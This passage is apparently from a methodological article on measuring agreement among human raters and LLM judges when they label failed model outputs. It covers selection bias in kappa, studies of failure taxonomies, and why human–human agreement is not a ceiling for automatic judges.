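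If a study has three or more raters, one of them can select the failures while the others supply the agreement figure. The failure counts and pairwise results given earlier for Dataset B are consistent with only one set of grades:

| Who failed the output | Outputs |
|---|---|
| All three raters | 12 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 4 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Rater 3 only | 8 |
| Rater 1 only | 1 |
| Rater 2 only | 1 |
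| Nobody | 70 |

Among the 28 outputs that Rater 3 failed, Raters 1 and 2 both failed 12, both passed 8, and split on the other 8, giving a raw agreement of 71% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.42. If the subset is instead the outputs that Rater 1 failed, or those that Rater 2 failed, it has 17 outputs, and the other two raters have a raw agreement of 76% and a kappa of 0.26. These kappas could be positive because the selection did not use the grades being compared.

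When a third rater selects the subset, that rater's mistakes end up in it. Rater 3 failed eight outputs that Raters 1 and 2 both passed. If those outputs are good, part of the 0.42 reflects agreement about passes. But removing them because both raters passed them would make the selection depend on the ratings being compared, as the earlier rules did, and kappa would fall to −0.25. The 0.42 therefore measures agreement on outputs that Rater 3 failed, some of which may not be true failures.

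Measuring agreement on failures requires several raters to grade a sample that includes passes. Some teams save money by showing a second rater only the outputs that the first one failed. They learn how many of those failures the second rater confirms, but not how many failures the first rater missed, so they can't compute specific agreement. A second rater who knows that every output has failed once may also look harder for faults.

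For graded scales, one can measure the spread of grades on each output separately, so that differences between outputs have no effect. Bove, Conti and Marella (2019), in *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement*, propose an index of this kind. They were concerned with language tests, where kappa can be low for native speakers simply because nearly all of them score at the top of the scale. For each grade except the highest, let *F* be the share of raters who gave that grade or a lower one. Their measure of spread is

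spread = 2 × sum of *F*(1 − *F*),

divided by the largest value it can take. If three raters give an output 1, 1 and 2 on a five-point scale, the result is 0.25. If they give it 1, 1 and 5, the result is 1. The average over all failures shows how far apart the raters were, although, like raw agreement, it gives no evidence that they could tell a bad failure from a mild one.

### Agreement on the kind of failure

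Researchers often compute kappa within a failure subset to see whether raters agree on what went wrong. The limits derived above do not apply to that kappa, because selecting failures fixes or constrains the pass/fail grades but not the failure categories.

Both raters failed 30 of the outputs in Dataset A. Suppose each rater attributed 10 of these failures to an invented fact, 10 to an ignored instruction and 10 to poor formatting. If they chose the same category for 24 of the 30, raw agreement is 80%, chance agreement is 33%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.70. Kappa for pass/fail is undefined on these 30 outputs because both raters failed every one.

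This calculation leaves out the 20 outputs that only one rater failed, because the other rater named no category for them. Some researchers include them by adding "no failure" as a fourth category. The raters then match on 24 of 50 outputs, and kappa falls to about 0.30 if the extra failures are spread evenly over the three categories. That figure mixes disagreement about whether an output failed with disagreement about why, so reporting the two separately is clearer. The 0.70 is biased too, because outputs that both raters failed are probably the clearest failures, and their causes may be easier to identify than those of the disputed ones.

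## What have studies found about human agreement on failed outputs?

A reviewer may have to notice that an output failed, locate the failure and name its cause. Each task depends on the one before, but published studies only partly support the expectation that reviewers agree less on each successive task. The studies' figures are hard to compare because researchers selected the failures in different ways and some raters were language models.

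### Noticing that an output failed

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) studied step-by-step instructions that language models wrote for everyday goals, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. Raters looked for critical failures, meaning omissions, contradictions, vague steps or other departures from a reference procedure that would stop someone from reaching the goal. In early pilots with 300 annotations, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.273. Many raters either flagged every difference from the reference or missed indisputable failures in text that read well.

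Chang and colleagues revised the training material and added examples of the boundary between harmless variation and critical failure. They then tested candidates from the crowdwork site Prolific, kept the three who understood the task best, and had them grade 200 outputs that needed no specialist knowledge. Alpha rose to 0.593. The increase can't be attributed to clearer rules alone, because the raters were also hand-picked.

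They also compared automatic judges with the majority grade of these three people. GPT-5 matched the majority on 83.7% of the outputs it failed and 82.4% of those it passed. For How2Judge, a smaller model that Chang and colleagues trained on GPT-5's labels, the figures were 79.6% and 81.4%. Both judges therefore agreed with people about as often on failures as on passes.

The percentages imply that the majority failed 98 of the 200 outputs, which helps explain the result. When failures are this common, good outputs that people failed by mistake make up a smaller share of the failure subset than they can when failures are rare. But the split compares a judge with people, so it is only indirect evidence of how well people agree with each other about failures.

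Li, Wu and colleagues, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, studied the news summaries in SummEval, where failures are mostly a small minority. They counted scores of 1 to 3 out of 5 as unacceptable and took the reference labels from three developers of summarization systems. In the table, precision is the share of summaries flagged as unacceptable that the developers also found unacceptable, and recall is the share of summaries the developers found unacceptable that were flagged.

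| Criterion | Unacceptable, according to developers | Crowdworkers: precision | Crowdworkers: recall | GPT-4: precision | GPT-4: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 46% | 22% | 79% | 48% |
| Consistency with the source | 9.6% | 8% | 17% | 65% | 71% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 9% | 30% | 52% | 43% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 24% | 17% | 44% | 69% |

Flagging summaries at random would give a precision equal to the developers' rate in the second column. The crowdworkers' precision is within about five points of that rate on every criterion, so their flags gave almost no information about which summaries the developers would reject.

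The crowdworkers could hardly tell good summaries from bad ones, even though their results on acceptable summaries look much better. For consistency, the developers found 90% of the summaries the crowdworkers passed acceptable, but they also found 90% of all the summaries acceptable. GPT-4, although long superseded, did far better than chance on all four criteria.

The developers' own agreement had reached 0.71 in their second round of scoring, so the material was clear enough for some people to agree on. Their labels still contained mistakes, because Li, Wu and colleagues found summaries with spelling errors that the developers had accepted as fluent and the models had flagged.

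A fairer way to test whether some outputs are harder to grade is to pick them without using the human grades. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) did this in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, which studied how a chat assistant answers questions about old conversations. (BM25 is a formula that scores text passages by the words they share with a question.) Two people independently graded 125 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. A hundred were a random sample from 877. The other 25 were answers that the automated grader had left unresolved or that could change the cutoff score the researchers were testing. Neither person knew why any answer had been included.

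On the random sample, the two graders agreed on 89 of the 96 answers that both marked correct or incorrect (92.7%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.79. On the whole packet, they agreed on 103 of 120 (85.8%), and kappa was 0.63. By subtraction, they agreed on 14 of the 24 added answers (58%). Selecting answers by the raters' own grades would lower agreement automatically, but the added answers were not selected that way, so they were harder to grade.

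They were not all failures, though, so the evidence concerns doubtful cases in general. Many also came from the same few questions. In one recurring dispute, the assistant said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The automated grader accepted five such answers under the rubric, and the two people rejected them. A rule on whether to accept an answer that contains the reference answer by chance would settle all five.

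### Locating the failure

Chang and colleagues also checked whether their three raters agreed on where a procedure first goes wrong. Alpha was 0.307, about half the alpha for whether it goes wrong at all. An omission may have no obvious location. In one of their examples, instructions for selling a share of an apartment leave out the 30 days that co-owners have to respond. One rater could place the failure at the notice to the co-owners, where the wait should begin, and another at the sale, which comes too early.

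Raters agreed more often on recorded runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents work on a task together. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 web-task runs that an automatic evaluator had marked as failures. Three people with software-engineering backgrounds independently picked the earliest step that showed a failure someone could act on. All three picked the same step in 73.9% of runs, and at least two did in 95.9%. These figures imply that two raters agreed 81% of the time on average.

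This figure is not corrected for chance, but chance agreement should be low when a run has many steps. The raters had practiced on examples with known labels and had the same guidance on which step to choose. Each run was also a log of separate events, so the raters did not have to decide where one step ended and the next began.

People sometimes agree more on the stage at which a failure occurred, and sometimes more on its type. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classified failures of systems in which a language model plans tasks and uses tools. Two people labeled each failure's type and the stage of work at which it occurred. For 150 failures from GitHub, Cohen's kappa was 0.69 for stage and 0.65 for type. For 80 failures from research papers, it was 0.61 for stage and 0.72 for type.

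### Naming the cause: a test in eleven languages

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, aimed to measure compositional collapse, a math mistake in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, but later drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted word problems in eleven languages. A single model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers and checked them for signs of collapse and other failure types. Among the 2,316 usable records, collapse appeared to be the most common failure for every model.

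Beesetty then asked native speakers, one per language, to review 179 of the transcripts, balancing the sample between answers the inspector had flagged and answers it had not. The reviewers first graded the final answer as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect answer, they also judged whether the model had picked up on an important part of the problem but later ignored it or applied it wrongly. They did not see the category's name or the inspector's verdict.

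On correctness, the reviewers and the inspector agreed on 97.8% of the transcripts, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. All four disagreements involved text that had been cut short. For the 142 answers that the reviewers judged wrong, these were the results on collapse:

| | Inspector: collapse | Inspector: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker: collapse | 38 | 14 |
| Native speaker: no collapse | 56 | 34 |

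They agreed on 72 of the 142 (50.7%), against 45.7% expected by chance, so kappa was 0.093. The selection used the correctness grade, not the category, so it did not force this result. The prevalence effect doesn't explain the low kappa either, since raw agreement was also low and PABAK was only 0.014.

A kappa that low could mean that the category was too vague for anyone to apply, or that the inspector applied it differently from people. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language ("second speakers" in the table) review the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier labels. Beesetty also reran the inspector model with the human reviewers' instructions.

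| Comparison on collapse | Answers | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second speakers | 121 | 83.5% | 0.659 |
| First speakers and original inspector | 121 | 50.4% | 0.074 |
| Second speakers and original inspector | 121 | 52.1% | 0.094 |
| First speakers and inspector with human instructions | 106 | 77.4% | 0.537 |
| Second speakers and inspector with human instructions | 106 | 82.1% | 0.636 |
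| Inspector with original and with human instructions | 106 | 58.5% | 0.197 |

People could apply the category fairly consistently, and so could the model once it had their instructions. On the same 106 answers, the original inspector's kappa with the second speakers was 0.147. The model's second set of labels agreed more with people's labels than with the model's first set.

The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original definition covered parts of a problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the definition given to people covered only parts it had noticed. The original prompt required the inspector to look for evidence of every failure type in every transcript, whereas people answered one yes/no question about answers they had already judged wrong. Only the people saw a worked example. Finally, the original prompt required the inspector to judge against the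 reference answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

The worked example also limits what we can conclude from the 0.659, because both rounds of reviewers and the model in the rerun saw the same one. They may have agreed because it led them to the same narrow reading of the category. A different example might produce different labels.

### "Unclear" grades

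The second speakers marked 21 of the 142 answers "Unclear", leaving 121 in the comparison. The model with human instructions marked 15 of those 121 as unclear, leaving 106. Excluding unclear answers, like excluding other skipped grades, probably raises agreement.

Beesetty checked how the handling of "Unclear" labels affects kappa for the two human rounds. If every "Unclear" counts as "no collapse", kappa barely changes, at 0.650. If every one counts as "collapse", kappa falls to 0.467, which is still far above the inspector's agreement with either group of people.

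The first speakers never used their "Not sure" option in 179 reviews. They may have been more confident, or may have thought the instructions discouraged it. Anyone comparing kappas from two studies should check whether both let raters abstain, because when raters must decide, the doubtful cases are included in the kappa.

### The order in which categories are tested

The original inspector could find evidence of several failure types in one answer. A program gave each failure a single label by testing for the types in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Of the 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence of more than one type. Of these, 761 had evidence of both collapse and "reasoning drift", in which the early steps are right but a later error carries through the rest of the solution.

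The program tested for collapse first. Testing for drift first instead changed the most common failure category for eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% on the same evidence.

The order of the tests does not explain the kappa of 0.093, because testing for collapse first meant that any evidence of collapse was enough for that label. But order matters when people must choose a single cause. Suppose two raters saw the same evidence in all 1,546 failures, but when both types applied, one always chose collapse and the other always chose drift. They would label at least 761 failures, or 49%, differently. A rule for overlapping categories, or letting raters choose several, would remove this disagreement.

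### Two mistranslated problems

The inspector found collapse in 66.2% of the 142 wrong answers, 1.81 times the 36.6% that the first speakers found. Beesetty split the results by language and found that much of the difference came from a round with only two problems.

In the English version of these problems, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The reference answer of 89% is based on all 702 puppies having spots, but the translated text supports an answer of 11%. None of the twelve models got either problem right in those two languages. The inspector found collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in the sample, while the first speaker found it in 4 and the second in 8. One reviewer noted without prompting that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the text never mentioned spots.

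Excluding this round lowers the ratio from 1.81 to 1.17 but raises kappa between the first speakers and the inspector only from 0.093 to 0.180. The defect therefore inflated the inspector's overall count more than it reduced agreement about individual answers. The round also included languages with intact translations, where the inspector still found much more collapse than people did. However, most of those answers were in Telugu, for which Beesetty was the first-round reviewer.

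### Limits of the comparison

Each round had only one reviewer per language, so nobody can separate differences between languages from differences between reviewers. In Swahili, the inspector found collapse in 81.8% of wrong answers, while the first speaker found it in 18.2%. The model outputs may have been unusually poor, or that speaker may have been unusually strict. The human kappa of 0.659 pools eleven pairs of people, so it doesn't describe any one pair. No third person settled the pairs' 20 disagreements.

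The 95% interval for that kappa runs from 0.51 to 0.79. The problems came from only eight templates filled in with different numbers, and the study covers a single category that Beesetty defined. It is good evidence that one inspector's prompt caused most of the gap, but weak evidence about how well people can name the causes of failures in general.

### Other failure taxonomies

Two other studies of human raters used more categories. Luan and colleagues asked their raters to pick a main category from four, one of which was repeating earlier steps without making progress. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people decided whether each of 17 error codes applied to recorded runs of AI agents on reasoning tasks.

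In other studies, all the raters were language models. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined why agents submit faulty code for finite element analysis after checking it themselves. Engineers use this analysis to simulate how structures bend and move. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, sorted ChatGPT conversations by whether they had failed and how. *BenchTrace* (2026) contains two models' labels of agents' failures on six tasks.

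| Study | Raters | Outputs compared | Kappa for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty | Two people per language | 121 answers the first person judged wrong and the second found clear | 0.66 (Cohen's) |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen | Two people | 150 failures from GitHub | 0.65 (Cohen's) |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen | Two people | 80 failures from research papers | 0.72 (Cohen's) |
| Luan and colleagues | Three people | 536 runs that an automatic evaluator failed | 0.62 (Fleiss') |
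| *AlphaDiana* | Two people | A selected set of recorded runs | 0.47 (Cohen's, all codes pooled) |
| Hamdi and colleagues | Three models | 249 submissions that failed benchmark tests | 0.55 to 0.88 (Fleiss', by category) |
| Potts and Sudhof | Two models | 10,000 conversations | 0.52 or 0.81 (Cohen's, by method) |
| *BenchTrace* | Two models | Failures that both models marked as core | 0.23 to 0.64 (Cohen's, by task) |

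Human agreement scores are mostly between 0.6 and 0.75, whether raters chose from two options or from the 65 types that Li, Bahsoon and Chen defined. The score in *AlphaDiana* is lower, although the two people agreed on 86.8% of their decisions. Most codes did not apply to most runs, so the two would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. If they applied codes equally often, each person marked a code as present in about 15% of decisions, and their specific agreement on presence was about 55%.

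All these raters had shared definitions, and some had practiced together first. In the pilot for *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the categories. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of 14 failure modes in multi-agent systems, has a reported kappa of 0.88, higher than any of the human studies in the table. Its developers worked with six expert annotators and refined the categories through repeated agreement studies. People can therefore learn to apply the categories the same way, but a new rater with only the written definitions might agree less. Luan and colleagues derived their four categories from MAST, and their raters reached a kappa of 0.62.

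Agreement between models is not a substitute for human agreement. In Beesetty's study, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used the original inspector's prompt and agreed with the inspector at a kappa of 0.333, but with the two groups of native speakers at only 0.064 and 0.090. Human agreement doesn't guarantee agreement between models either. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people applying a taxonomy of reasoning failures agreed at a kappa of 0.906. When two model judges labeled 600 outputs, they agreed on 90.3% of "no failure" cases, but on only 7.7% of cases in a category for needless extra computation and none in one for a small early error that spreads unnoticed.

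A study's method can also raise agreement between models. When two models read raw transcripts, Potts and Sudhof got a kappa of 0.62 for whether a conversation failed and 0.52 for the type of failure. When both models instead read a short report of signals that models had already tagged, such as user frustration, the figures rose to 0.84 and 0.81. Part of that gain may come from both models starting from the same interpretation. *BenchTrace* leaves out failures that only one model marked as core or that the two located in different places, so its kappas cover only cases where the models already agreed on the first two tasks.

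In the finite element study, people reviewed more than 20 failed runs to develop the categories, but three models did the labeling. The models gave identical sets of labels to 104 of the 249 submissions, and a fourth model settled the other 145. The models assigned "ineffective test assertions" in 3.1% of judgments and "unverified post-test modification" in 4.7%, yet kappa was 0.55 for the first and 0.88 for the second, so rarity alone does not explain the differences in kappa. A labeler can see in the log whether an agent changed its code after the last test, but has to use judgment to assess the quality of a test.

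### Selection, definition or difficulty?

No study has measured all three causes on the same outputs, so the exact contribution of each to the drop is unknown. Selection can account for the whole drop when someone recomputes pass/fail kappa on failures chosen by the same raters' grades, but none of the low figures in this section were computed that way. Rare failures also lower agreement, but they can't explain why the crowdworkers' flags on SummEval were barely better than random.

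Definitions and training have the largest measured effects on agreement. Agreement rose by about 0.3 in both *How2Everything* and *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* after researchers clarified the task and trained or selected raters. In Beesetty's experiment, new instructions alone raised kappa by 0.49 and closed nearly all the gap between the model and the native speakers. Because that gap was between a model and people, it provides little evidence about how much a better definition would help people who already agree at 0.66.

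Real difficulty in grading is the explanation for disagreement with the least direct evidence. The best evidence comes from Knight and colleagues, whose graders agreed on 93% of random answers and 58% of the added ones. Because there were only 24 added answers, the true rate for those could be from about 39% to 76%. Even trained raters with written definitions rarely exceeded a kappa of 0.75 when naming a cause. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from real difficulty, and some from vagueness that another revision of the rubric could remove. To separate the two, researchers could identify failures with an outside test, have new raters grade them under the old and revised rubrics, and see which disagreements persist.

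## Is human agreement an upper limit for an automatic judge?

An automatic judge that is more accurate than the human raters can agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. If two people give the same grade to 82% of outputs, for example, such a judge could match each of them on more than 82%. Human agreement is therefore not a general upper limit on automatic performance, although many researchers treat it as one. Errors in the human labels do limit how well a correct judge can score, but that limit is usually higher than human–human agreement. It depends on how many raters produced each label and whether they make the same mistakes.

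### Where the claim came from

An early version of the idea that human agreement is an upper limit comes from research on programs that work out which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "crane" is a bird or a machine. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, set the lower bound at the score of a program that ignores the sentence and always picks the word's most common meaning, which is right about 75% of the time for ambiguous words. For the upper bound, they assumed that "our ability to measure performance" depends mostly on how well human judges agree.

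Gale and colleagues cited an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, in which nine people sorted sentences containing common nouns by meaning and agreed 68% of the time. They concluded that one could hardly use labels this noisy to tell whether a program beats the 75% baseline, which is a claim about measurement and not a claim that no program could exceed 68%. They then looked for an easier task. Five people judged whether a word had the same meaning in both passages of a pair, for 82 pairs, and agreement was 96.8%.

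However, Jorgensen's 68% is agreement among individuals, whereas the 96.8% is how often a judge matched the majority of the five, with the judge's own vote counted toward that majority. The published counts imply that two of these judges agreed about 94% of the time.

Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, repeat the point about measurement and add that "human agreement is generally viewed as the upper bound on automatic performance". Their example is WordNet, a dictionary database with such fine distinctions that people choosing a word's sense agree only 75% of the time. They ask whether any program could reach 95% agreement with the human choices. A program probably couldn't, but it could exceed 75%. Suppose two people are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and never pick the same wrong sense. To agree 75% of the time, each must be right √0.75 ≈ 87% of the time,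 so a program that is always right would match each of them on about 87% of the words.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim. They found many papers that assert it, and they quote six of them, including the two above. None of the papers they found cites a source that establishes the claim, and neither they nor a professional literature search service found one.

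They also used the search service to look for counterexamples. Among about 100 candidate papers, it found six that together reported 20 systems scoring above human agreement, on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes. For these 20 systems, the median human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84. Because the search targeted such cases, the number doesn't show how common they are, but one sound counterexample is enough to refute a universal limit.

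Some of the 20 comparisons are unsound. Most compare a system's F1 (the same quantity as specific agreement) with the raters' agreement, which is sometimes a kappa. Boguslav and Cohen justify this by noting that F1 and kappa are equal when chance agreement is near zero, as when people mark phrases in a long text. But chance agreement is high on a yes/no task such as spotting lies in courtroom testimony, where the raters' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. A program could get an F1 above 0.20 on that task by guessing.

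### Why a judge can match people more than they match each other

Suppose two raters each grade 90% of outputs correctly on a pass/fail scale, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so raw agreement is 82%. A judge that is always right matches a rater whenever that rater is right, which is 90% of the time.

An imperfect judge can still match each rater on more than 82% of outputs. If it is right with probability *q*, and its mistakes are also independent of the raters', it matches each rater with probability 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which is above 82% when *q* is above 90%. A judge with 95% accuracy would match each rater on 86% of outputs.

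A correct judge agrees with Rater 1 on every output that Rater 1 graded correctly. Rater 2 gets some of those outputs wrong, but also agrees with Rater 1 on outputs where both make the same mistake. In the example, the first effect lowers agreement by 9 percentage points and the second raises it by 1, so Rater 2 agrees with Rater 1 on 82% of outputs, compared with 90% for a correct judge. A correct judge therefore agrees with Rater 1 more often than Rater 2 does, unless the raters make many of the same mistakes.

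The same holds for agreement on failures. When 2% of outputs were bad, the earlier raters with 95% accuracy had a specific agreement on failures of only 30%. A judge that is always correct would have a specific agreement of 43% with either rater. If 10% of outputs were bad, the raters would have a specific agreement of 66% with each other, and the judge would have 79% with either of them.

### Simulations, and when a model loses

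Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim with simulated raters. Each item had one numerical feature, and a higher value made a rater more likely to label the item positive. Both raters followed the same rule, but because it only set a probability, they often labeled the same item differently. Richie and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 items, half labeled by each rater, and tested it on 100 new items that both raters had labeled.

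Over 100 runs, the average kappa was about 0.35 between the model and a rater, but 0.16 between the two raters. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, while the raters sometimes chose the other one. If an item has a 70% chance of a positive label, two raters agree on it 58% of the time, but a model that always says "positive" agrees with each of them 70% of the time. Since the simulated raters were identical, the result also applies to one person grading twice, so a model can match someone's grades more often than that person would on another day.

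Richie and colleagues then varied how much the raters differed in strictness, how consistently they applied their own rule, how heavily they relied on a second feature hidden from the model, and whether the model's predictions had a random element. The model agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations of these conditions.

All eight losses involved the hidden feature, and in seven of them the model's predictions were also partly random. In the eighth, the raters were equally strict and very consistent, and the hidden feature had its greatest weight. Differences in strictness between the raters helped the model, because it learned a threshold between theirs and so was closer to each rater than they were to each other.

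The 46 wins don't show how often a real judge would win, because Richie and colleagues chose the settings so that both outcomes would occur. Their model also learned from the raters' labels. A language model that only follows a written rubric may be much stricter or more lenient than the raters, and could then lose to them even without a hidden feature. Real judges can also lack information that raters have, and a judge that can't open the sources an answer cites will lose to raters who can.

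Human agreement still helps predict a judge's score. Across the runs of the first simulation, the correlation between the raters' agreement and the model's agreement with them was 0.48. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that, with real model outputs, automatic judges matched the most common human label more often when more of the five raters had chosen it. Low human agreement is a reason to expect a low score from a judge, but it isn't an upper limit on that score.

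### Three different "human ceilings"

Papers use the phrase "human ceiling" for at least three quantities. Human–human agreement is how well two individual raters agree. The single-human level is how well one further rater would agree with the reference label. The label-noise ceiling is how well a judge that knows every true grade would agree with that label. For independent raters with 90% accuracy and a majority vote as the label, they are:

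| Raters per label | Human–human agreement | Single-human level | Label-noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| 3 | 82% | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 82% | 89% | 99% |

Adding raters makes the label more accurate, which raises the last two columns. It has no effect on how often two individuals agree.

For numeric scores, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives the same three quantities from classical test theory, the standard statistical model of test scores, in which each score is a true score plus an error. The true score is the average that the whole population of such raters would give the item. Errors average to zero and are unrelated to the true score and to other raters' errors.

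Let *T* be the variance of the true scores across items, *E* the variance of one rater's errors, and *k* the number of raters whose scores are averaged to make the label. Averaging *k* independent errors divides their variance by *k*, so

*r* = reliability of one rater = *T* / (*T* + *E*)

*R* = reliability of the averaged label = *T* / (*T* + *E*/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

These are the intraclass correlations for a single rater and for a panel's mean. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Because the errors are independent, the covariance is *T* in all three comparisons:

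1. Two raters each have variance *T* + *E*, so their correlation is *T* / (*T* + *E*) = *r*.
2. A further rater has variance *T* + *E* and the label has variance *T* + *E*/*k*, so their correlation is √(*r* · *R*).
3. A judge that always gives the true score has variance *T*, so its correlation with the label is *T* / √(*T*(*T* + *E*/*k*)) = √*R*.

If true scores and errors vary equally (*T* = *E* = 1), then *r* = 0.5. With two raters, *R* = 1/1.5 = 0.67, which gives 0.50 for human–human agreement, √(0.5 × 0.67) = 0.58 for the single-human level and √0.67 = 0.82 for the label-noise ceiling. With other numbers of raters, the figures are:

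| Raters per label (*r* = 0.5) | Human–human agreement | Single-human level | Label-noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

A judge that correlates at 0.65 with a two-rater average is therefore above both human figures, but well below what a correct judge would reach. Treating 0.50 as the ceiling would lead to the wrong conclusion that the judge had no room to improve.

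The single-human level applies only to an additional rater whose scores did not contribute to the label. If two raters correlate at *r* = 0.5 and the label is the average of their scores, each rater's correlation with the label is 0.87. That is higher than a correct judge could reach, because the rater's own errors are part of the label.

Essay-scoring research usually reports quadratic-weighted kappa instead of correlation. Uto shows that the two are nearly equal if the judge's scores have the same mean and spread as the labels, and that kappa is lower otherwise. Labels that contain errors are more spread out than true scores, so even a judge that reported every true score exactly would have a slightly lower kappa than correlation. In the two-rater example, its kappa would be about 0.80 and its correlation about 0.82.

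Uto checked the formulas on simulated essays scored from 0 to 10. In the noisiest setting, human–human kappa was 0.48 and the single-human level was 0.56. The ceiling calculated from the formula was 0.81, and a simulated judge given the true scores reached 0.80.

### Essays with two raters

Uto then applied the formulas to two public collections of student essays. ASAP has eight essay prompts, with between 723 and 1,805 essays each. ELLIPSE consists of essays by English learners, scored separately on six traits such as grammar and cohesion. Every essay in both has scores from two raters. Uto trained a scoring model based on BERT, an early and fairly small language model, and also listed published results from a stronger system for each collection. These are the averages, in quadratic-weighted kappa:

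| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human agreement | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Single-human level | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Label-noise ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger system | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On average across the ASAP prompts, the BERT model almost exactly matches human–human agreement, but it is 0.17 below the label-noise ceiling and also below the single-human level. Treating human–human agreement as the upper limit would therefore wrongly imply that the model had solved the task. Results also differ widely between prompts. On one prompt, BERT reached 0.698 while the two raters reached 0.814, so it fell short of every human standard.

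ELLIPSE's raters agree much less than ASAP's, and its figures almost match the worked example with *r* = 0.5. The gap between human–human agreement and the label-noise ceiling is 0.32, compared with 0.17 for ASAP. So human–human agreement is most misleading as a ceiling when raters are noisiest, which is also when researchers are most likely to blame a judge's low score on the raters.

The stronger systems beat the single-human level on both collections, but the margins are uncertain because the ASAP system appears to have used slightly different target scores for most prompts, and the ELLIPSE system used a different split of the essays into training and test sets.

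### Speeches with 80 raters

Uto had only two raters per essay, so the single-human level had to be calculated from the model. A collection of 140 short English speeches allows direct measurement because about 80 trained raters scored every speech from 0 to 10 on ten criteria. Uehara (2026) analyzed these scores in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*. For fluency, the average correlation was 0.39 between two raters and 0.62 between one rater and the mean score, and the label-noise ceiling was about 0.99.

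The formula √(*r* · *R*) gives 0.60 for the single-human level, close to the measured 0.62. But the median rater's correlation with the mean was 0.73, so more than half of the raters did better than the average, and some did much worse. Uto's derivation assumes that all raters make errors of the same size, which was clearly not true of these raters.

Uehara's system, which combines measurements of speech timing with a language model's rating, had a correlation of 0.82 with the mean score. The title says that this "beats the single-human ceiling", meaning 0.62, but most of the raters exceed 0.62, so it isn't a ceiling. The more informative result is that the system did better than 81% of the raters, while about 15 raters did better than the system. Uehara works for the company that built the system.

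### What carries over to model outputs

People produced all the essays and speeches. The derivations also apply to model outputs because they don't depend on who or what produced an item. The numbers can't be reused, though, since *r* depends on the raters, the rubric and how much the outputs differ in quality.

Values near 0.5 occur with model outputs. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people scored language models' interpretations of what speakers had said, and single-rater reliability ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 across criteria.

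Confusing the three quantities also affects how researchers interpret judges of model outputs. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.78 between the mean score of three automatic judges and the mean score of three people. It describes this as at least as high as the correlation between individual people, which is about 0.71. But if individual people correlate at 0.71, one further person's scores would correlate at about 0.79 with the three-person mean, and the mean of three further people would correlate at about 0.88. The three judges together therefore did about as well as one further person would, and worse than another panel of three people would.

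*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) measured both its judge and its human raters by their agreement with individual raters. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and individual raters and 0.76 between raters, although a correct judge could still score above 0.76. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared judges with a person left out of the panel on three software-engineering benchmarks, and even the best judges scored lower than that person.

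For pass/fail grades, one can estimate the three quantities from the raters' accuracy. Take Dataset B, and suppose that its three raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The numbers of outputs with zero, one, two and three fail grades then imply that about 21% of the outputs are true failures, that each rater catches 82% of these, and that each wrongly fails 4% of the good outputs. From those estimates it follows that:

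| Dataset B | Raw agreement | Specific agreement on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 88% | 71% |
| A fourth rater with the majority vote | 92% | 80% |
| A correct judge with the majority vote | 98% | 95% |

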